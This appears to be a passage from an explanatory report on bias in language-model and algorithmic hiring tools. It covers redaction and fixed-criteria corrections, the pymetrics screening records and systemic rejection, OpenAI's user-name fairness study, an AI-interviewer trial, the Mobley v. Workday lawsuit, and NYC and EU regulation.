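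Deleting names also leaves in place the kind of wording that raised salary estimates in the study by Keita and colleagues. An employer who deleted everything correlated with gender or race would have to delete colleges, languages and work experience, which would leave the model less information to judge applicants by.

Christian and Mazor let two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen, send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and read the copy's answer. When the redaction was correct, both models mostly accepted the copy's decision, and no significant preference for any group remained. But when the models wrote the redacted prompt themselves and were told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its calls and Qwen in 78%. It would be simpler for the employer to redact the application and send only that version to the model.

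### Order, separate scores and fixed criteria

Changing the procedure requires no access to the model and no guess about which words reveal gender. Running each comparison in both orders corrects for position bias, but a preference for one group will remain because it appears in both orders.

Rozado's gender gap almost vanished when models scored candidates separately. But in Tan and colleagues' test, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points for both separate scores and head-to-head choices. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best- and worst-treated of eight groups, but the models agreed on the ranking of the groups far more than chance would explain. Separate scoring can also make a shortlist depend on tiny differences. Versions of a candidate with the same qualifications should all have tied for the top score, but the average group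 had a top scorer in only about 30% of the jobs.

An employer can also limit what the model judges. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant criteria, such as grades, coursework and work experience. OpenAI's GPT-5 models graded every application on each criterion, and a statistical formula combined the grades to predict the admissions score.

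The researchers compared this with a formula that used text embeddings, the long lists of numbers that stand for a document's content. To imitate prejudiced human assessors, they added an average of *b* points to men's past scores and subtracted *b* from women's, then trained both formulas on the altered scores. For the embeddings, the gap between male and female versions of an application should be:

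gap = baseline gap + 2*b* × 0.91

Changing the applicant's apparent gender shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by 0.91. If this shift were 0, the embeddings would contain no information about gender and the formula would inherit none of the prejudice. With *b* = 1, the formula inherits 1.82 of the 2 points. At the largest bias tested, *b* = 2.5, almost no women reached the top 20%.

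Redacting the applications first guarantees equal scores in a paired audit, because the male and female versions become the same text. But a program could still infer gender from the redacted documents. Given the documents of a randomly chosen man and woman, it would correctly identify the man's 81% of the time, compared with 62% if it used the 396 grades instead. The formula could therefore learn to give lower scores to applications that resembled women's, and a paired audit would not detect this.

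Fixed criteria gave almost no gap in the paired audit at any level of prejudice. They also produced the best-qualified and most gender-balanced intake. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the researchers measured quality by the admissions officers' original scores, and those officers had assessed much the same things as the criteria. Writing such criteria also takes a lot of expert time. Still, they were the only correction tested here that improved both the treatment of women and the quality of the selection. An employer could try a shorter version by having a model grade each job requirement separately.

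### Overcorrection and the choice of target

One apparently neutral correction in the same experiment harmed women. Isley and colleagues scored a male and a female version of each application and used a weighted average of the two, which by definition gives both versions the same score. Before the researchers added any prejudice, the embedding formula scored female versions about 0.64 points higher, though with a wide margin of error. With equal weights, averaging would lower each woman's score by about 0.32 points and raise each man's by the same amount.

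The researchers think the 0.64 points probably reflected real qualifications that the embeddings did not capture, such as aspects of past academic performance, rather than favouritism. Once they accounted for the listed criteria, they found no significant gender difference in the officers' scores. Averaging therefore penalised women for favouritism they had not received, and it produced a weaker intake.

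Deducting a fixed number of points from a favoured group is no safer. Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models favoured women and Black candidates over others with the same skills and experience, but treated them less favourably when that information was missing. A fixed deduction would therefore be too small for some of these candidates and too large for others.

A correction can also target outcomes directly. Isley and colleagues tested a method that removes gender information from the embeddings. If the removal is complete, women's share of those admitted must equal their share of applicants. If 1,000 applicants, half of them women, competed for 200 places, and 120 of the 200 strongest were women, equal shares would give women only 100 places, and 20 of those 120 would lose out to weaker men. In the experiment, this method selected a lower-scoring intake than fixed criteria did.

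Equal treatment has the opposite limitation, since it leaves any difference in qualifications in place. Isley and colleagues simulated assessors who overvalued degrees in economics, business and engineering, which were held mostly by men. Changing an applicant's apparent gender did not affect the result of the formula based on fixed criteria, but the formula learned to overvalue those degrees, and the quality of the intake fell. Anyone who thinks such degrees deserve the extra weight would not think the formula needed correcting.

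Karvonen and Marks compared identical résumés, so their results don't show how the internal edit affects groups whose qualifications differ. Testing that requires résumés that preserve the real links between group and qualifications. *PopResume* (2026) provides such a dataset, which lets researchers trace how much of a disparity comes from, for example, years of experience and how much from a detail that merely signals race. An employer who wants equal treatment would remove only the part that comes from the signal, while one who wants equal outcomes would also have to offset the difference in experience.

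People disagree about which of these an employer owes to applicants. Anthropic's researchers declined to say whether a bias in favour of disadvantaged groups needs correcting, citing the long dispute over affirmative action, and presented their prompts as a way for others to adjust it. An employer who uses fixed criteria that leave out group membership takes one side of that dispute, because the criteria prevent the employer from giving it any weight.

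Identical treatment is harder to defend as the only goal when the bias concerns disability. Wang and colleagues note that US law emphasises reasonable accommodation for disabled people, not merely the same treatment. If an employer deletes every mention of disability from an application, the model can't penalise the applicant for it, but it also lacks the information to distinguish a career break for medical treatment from any other break.

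## Records from hiring systems in use

Nearly all the evidence on language models and hiring comes from experiments that involved no real hiring decisions. Employers and software vendors seldom share records of their screening decisions, and the largest set that independent researchers have studied comes from software that was not a language model. The other evidence from outside the laboratory is a study of ChatGPT requests, a trial of AI interviewers and a lawsuit against the software company Workday.

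### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover nearly 3.4 million people, who submitted about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data but could not edit or veto the Stanford-led team's findings.

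Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics built to measure traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, who served as examples of good candidates, from random profiles in its database. The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended about 58% of a position's applicants. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so employers were unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation.

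The results show how real people fared with automated screening, and how much an auditor's conclusion about a tool can depend on how the auditor groups its decisions. These classifiers did not read résumés or any other text, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of the period, so the results can't show how a language model would have treated the same applicants.

### The four-fifths rule, one position at a time

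Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, describes it. If *s* is the share of a group that passes and *t* is the share of the most successful group that passes, then:

impact ratio = *s*/*t*

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also too large to put down to chance. Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 White applicants for a job and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below the limit. The test for chance is:

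*z* = (*t* − *s*)/√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)] = 0.15/0.061 ≈ 2.5

Here *p* is the combined pass rate of both groups (55%), and *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in each. A *z* of at least 1.96 is statistically significant, so this job shows adverse impact. With the same pass rates but only 40 Black and 80 White applicants, *z* would be about 1.6, and the job would not show adverse impact by this test.

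Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, well above the limit. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled their data in the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But the US guidelines apply the limit to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues did the same, many positions fell below it.

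| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most successful group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers at Stanford HAI, says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to such positions. Those figures are actually shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are 31% and 19%.

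Stanford HAI attributes the difference to opposite gaps that cancel out in an average. But clear reversals were rare in the data, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. The average probably shrank more because it included many positions with smaller gaps. The last row of the table implies that, in the positions that failed, pymetrics recommended Black applicants about 29 percentage points less often than the most successful group. Across all positions, the gap between Black and White applicants was under 6 points.

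Chance can't explain most of these failures. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of positions they tested, but not for always comparing a group with whichever group did best, which also produces false alarms. However, chance should have produced about as many false alarms for Hispanic applicants as for Black applicants, because the two groups were of similar size. Only 6 of 748 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, compared with 82 of 772 for Black applicants.

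The count may be too low. The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not.

Gender made little difference. The classifiers recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men, and 17 positions showed adverse impact against women, compared with one against men. When applicants were grouped by both race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Both figures are higher than the 26% for all Black applicants, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because the highest recommendation rate among eight groups tends to be further above the rest than the highest among four.

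### Real applicants with different qualifications

A paired audit of these classifiers would find no gap, because they never received a name, so by that test they meet the equal-treatment standard. The racial gaps must come from differences in how the groups played the games and in how each classifier weighted the results.

The gaps may come from the training examples. If an employer's current staff come mostly from one group, the classifier may reward ways of playing that are more common in that group. Pymetrics tried to remove such effects from each model before using it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. Real applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics checked its models, which could explain why gaps appeared anyway.

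Whether the gaps were unfair depends on whether the games predict good work. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well they do, or of the applicants' abilities. The applicants also came from many countries, and only about 35% of those who gave a country were in the United States, so some of the gap between racial groups could reflect differences between countries. A difference in outcomes can be enough for US regulators to investigate a tool, but it doesn't by itself make the tool illegal.

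Stanford HAI writes that the system "discriminated" and that such tools increase racial bias, which is more than this evidence shows. Showing an increase would require knowing whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The records also end at the recommendation stage, when an average position still had about 1,400 recommended applicants, most of whom presumably never got an interview.

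Records of this kind can nevertheless show what laboratory audits of résumés cannot: who applies for which job, whether one group does worse on a supposedly neutral test, and what happens to a person who applies to several employers that use the same software.

### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant fails the screening for every position they apply to. This is a concern because many employers buy screening tools from the same few vendors. By May 2023, for example, over 60% of the 100 largest US companies were using algorithms from HireVue, another screening company. Someone rejected by one employer may therefore get much the same assessment from the next.

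Different employers shared 42 of pymetrics' models, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model received the same score. Even where the models differed, pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so each score was based on largely the same evidence.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected 42% of applicants and the decisions were independent, the chance of being rejected everywhere would be about 3% (0.42⁴) after four applications and about 0.02% (0.42¹⁰) after ten. Bommasani and colleagues did a more exact calculation using each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher than independent decisions would produce for every number of applications.

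The 4% figure describes only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it describes roughly 3,600 people out of 35,712. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

Some of this clustering would occur without a shared vendor, because a weak applicant is likely to fail with many employers. To test whether the clustering was specific to algorithms, the researchers examined the 83,000 fictitious applications in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. Rejections there closely matched the rate expected if employers decided independently. The researchers conclude in a piece for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that something different is happening in algorithmic hiring.

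The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so their experiment included no applicants who were weak candidates for every job. If human recruiters had judged the real pymetrics applicants, they might also have rejected the same people repeatedly. The records show that rejections clustered, but not how much of the clustering came from the shared vendor.

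The researchers used a simulation to estimate how many applications a person would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants applied only to the kinds of job that people with overlapping applications had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

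Language models could produce the same problem, since many employers may use the same few models. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, even models from different developers agreed more after post-training than before about whom to reject.

### ChatGPT under different user names

In OpenAI's user-name study, released in October 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025, Eloundou and colleagues examined a widely used language model. The study is part record and part experiment, because the requests came from real users but the researchers chose the names and generated new replies.

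ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had one in about 15% of chats. The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from paying users and had GPT-4o sort them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter. They also had GPT-4o judge the pairs of replies for harmful stereotypes, without showing it which name had received which reply.

Chance alone can produce a pair that fits a stereotype. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose between the two meanings at random, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter would do the opposite. The researchers therefore used a net rate:

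net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

In this example it is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be when the name has no effect.

The table adds the results of a later test, which OpenAI included in its safety report on GPT-5.5.

| Model | Requests | Net rate of harmful gender stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Real requests | About 0.1% overall, above 2% for stories |
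| Five later models, up to o1 | Real requests | Below 0.1% overall, below 1% for every task |
| GPT-5.1 | Difficult prompts | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | Difficult prompts | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | Difficult prompts | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | Difficult prompts | 1.12% |

For the last four figures, OpenAI chose over 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias, then divided the scores by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. That division is only a rough adjustment, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable, and the last four figures don't mean that newer models stereotype more. The second half shows no clear improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

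OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. It reports lower rates of harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but the race results are less reliable. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4o's ratings agreed less closely with those of human raters for race. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

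Models can also show few visible stereotypes and still give different groups consistently different advice. Born and colleagues found that models recommended higher salaries to men. A judge comparing two replies that suggest $98,000 and $100,000 might pass both because neither contains an obvious stereotype, even if the lower figure usually went to women.

Changing only the name also leaves out anything else that reveals a user's gender or race, such as writing style or choice of topic. The rates cover only how ChatGPT treats its own users, not how it treats job candidates.

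### A trial of AI interviewers

Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, from March 2026, describes a trial with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions to randomly assign applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made the hiring decisions.

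Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. The article gives no offer rates by gender or race. Its only result on bias comes from a survey, in which participants reported gender discrimination half as often after AI interviews as after human ones.

That is an encouraging sign about applicants' experience of the interview, but applicants can't see how a recruiter treated anyone else, so they may miss discrimination or suspect it wrongly. The AI also didn't judge the candidates. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could learn much more by comparing the gap between men's and women's offer rates after each kind of interview.

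### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the company in 2023, and other applicants have since joined the suit. They allege that its screening tools disproportionately reject people who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled.

Much of the case concerns disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than others whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can opt into, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Lin later ruled, HR Dive reported, that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under federal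 age discrimination law.

On 22 June 2026, Lin denied most of Workday's motion to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the claims under California's employment discrimination law can go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from its headquarters in the state. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the company will have to defend itself against allegations from applicants across the country.

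Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim over asthma and past cancer. The theory is that the software picks up signs of illness, such as career gaps, even when no diagnosis is mentioned. ChatGPT penalised parental-leave gaps in Frermann and colleagues' experiment, but that isn't evidence about Workday's product.

Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. HR Dive adds that Lin also dismissed a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures in its own hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 6 July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims.

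None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and colleagues work, also notes that the June decision isn't a final ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's tools caused the rejections and that the affected groups fared worse as a result. The pymetrics records suggest that the answer could depend on whether analysts pool all employers or examine each position.

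The lawsuit also isn't specifically about language models. Accounts of the case refer to algorithmic or AI-driven screening, which doesn't necessarily involve a language model, and Mobley sued only months after ChatGPT's launch. If the case continues, the parties may have to exchange evidence about how the tools work, which could lead to the release of records that researchers seldom get.

The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order doesn't end private lawsuits such as Mobley's.

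### Legal requirements for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. A vendor can give an independent auditor data from several employers, and the city's example calculation appears to pool the data. Bommasani and colleagues object that pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. They also cite research showing that employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them, which has limited the law's effect.

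The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as high risk any AI system intended for recruitment, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Gao and colleagues summarise the main duties as conformity assessments, which check a system against the Act's requirements, and continued monitoring. The duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the start date may have changed.
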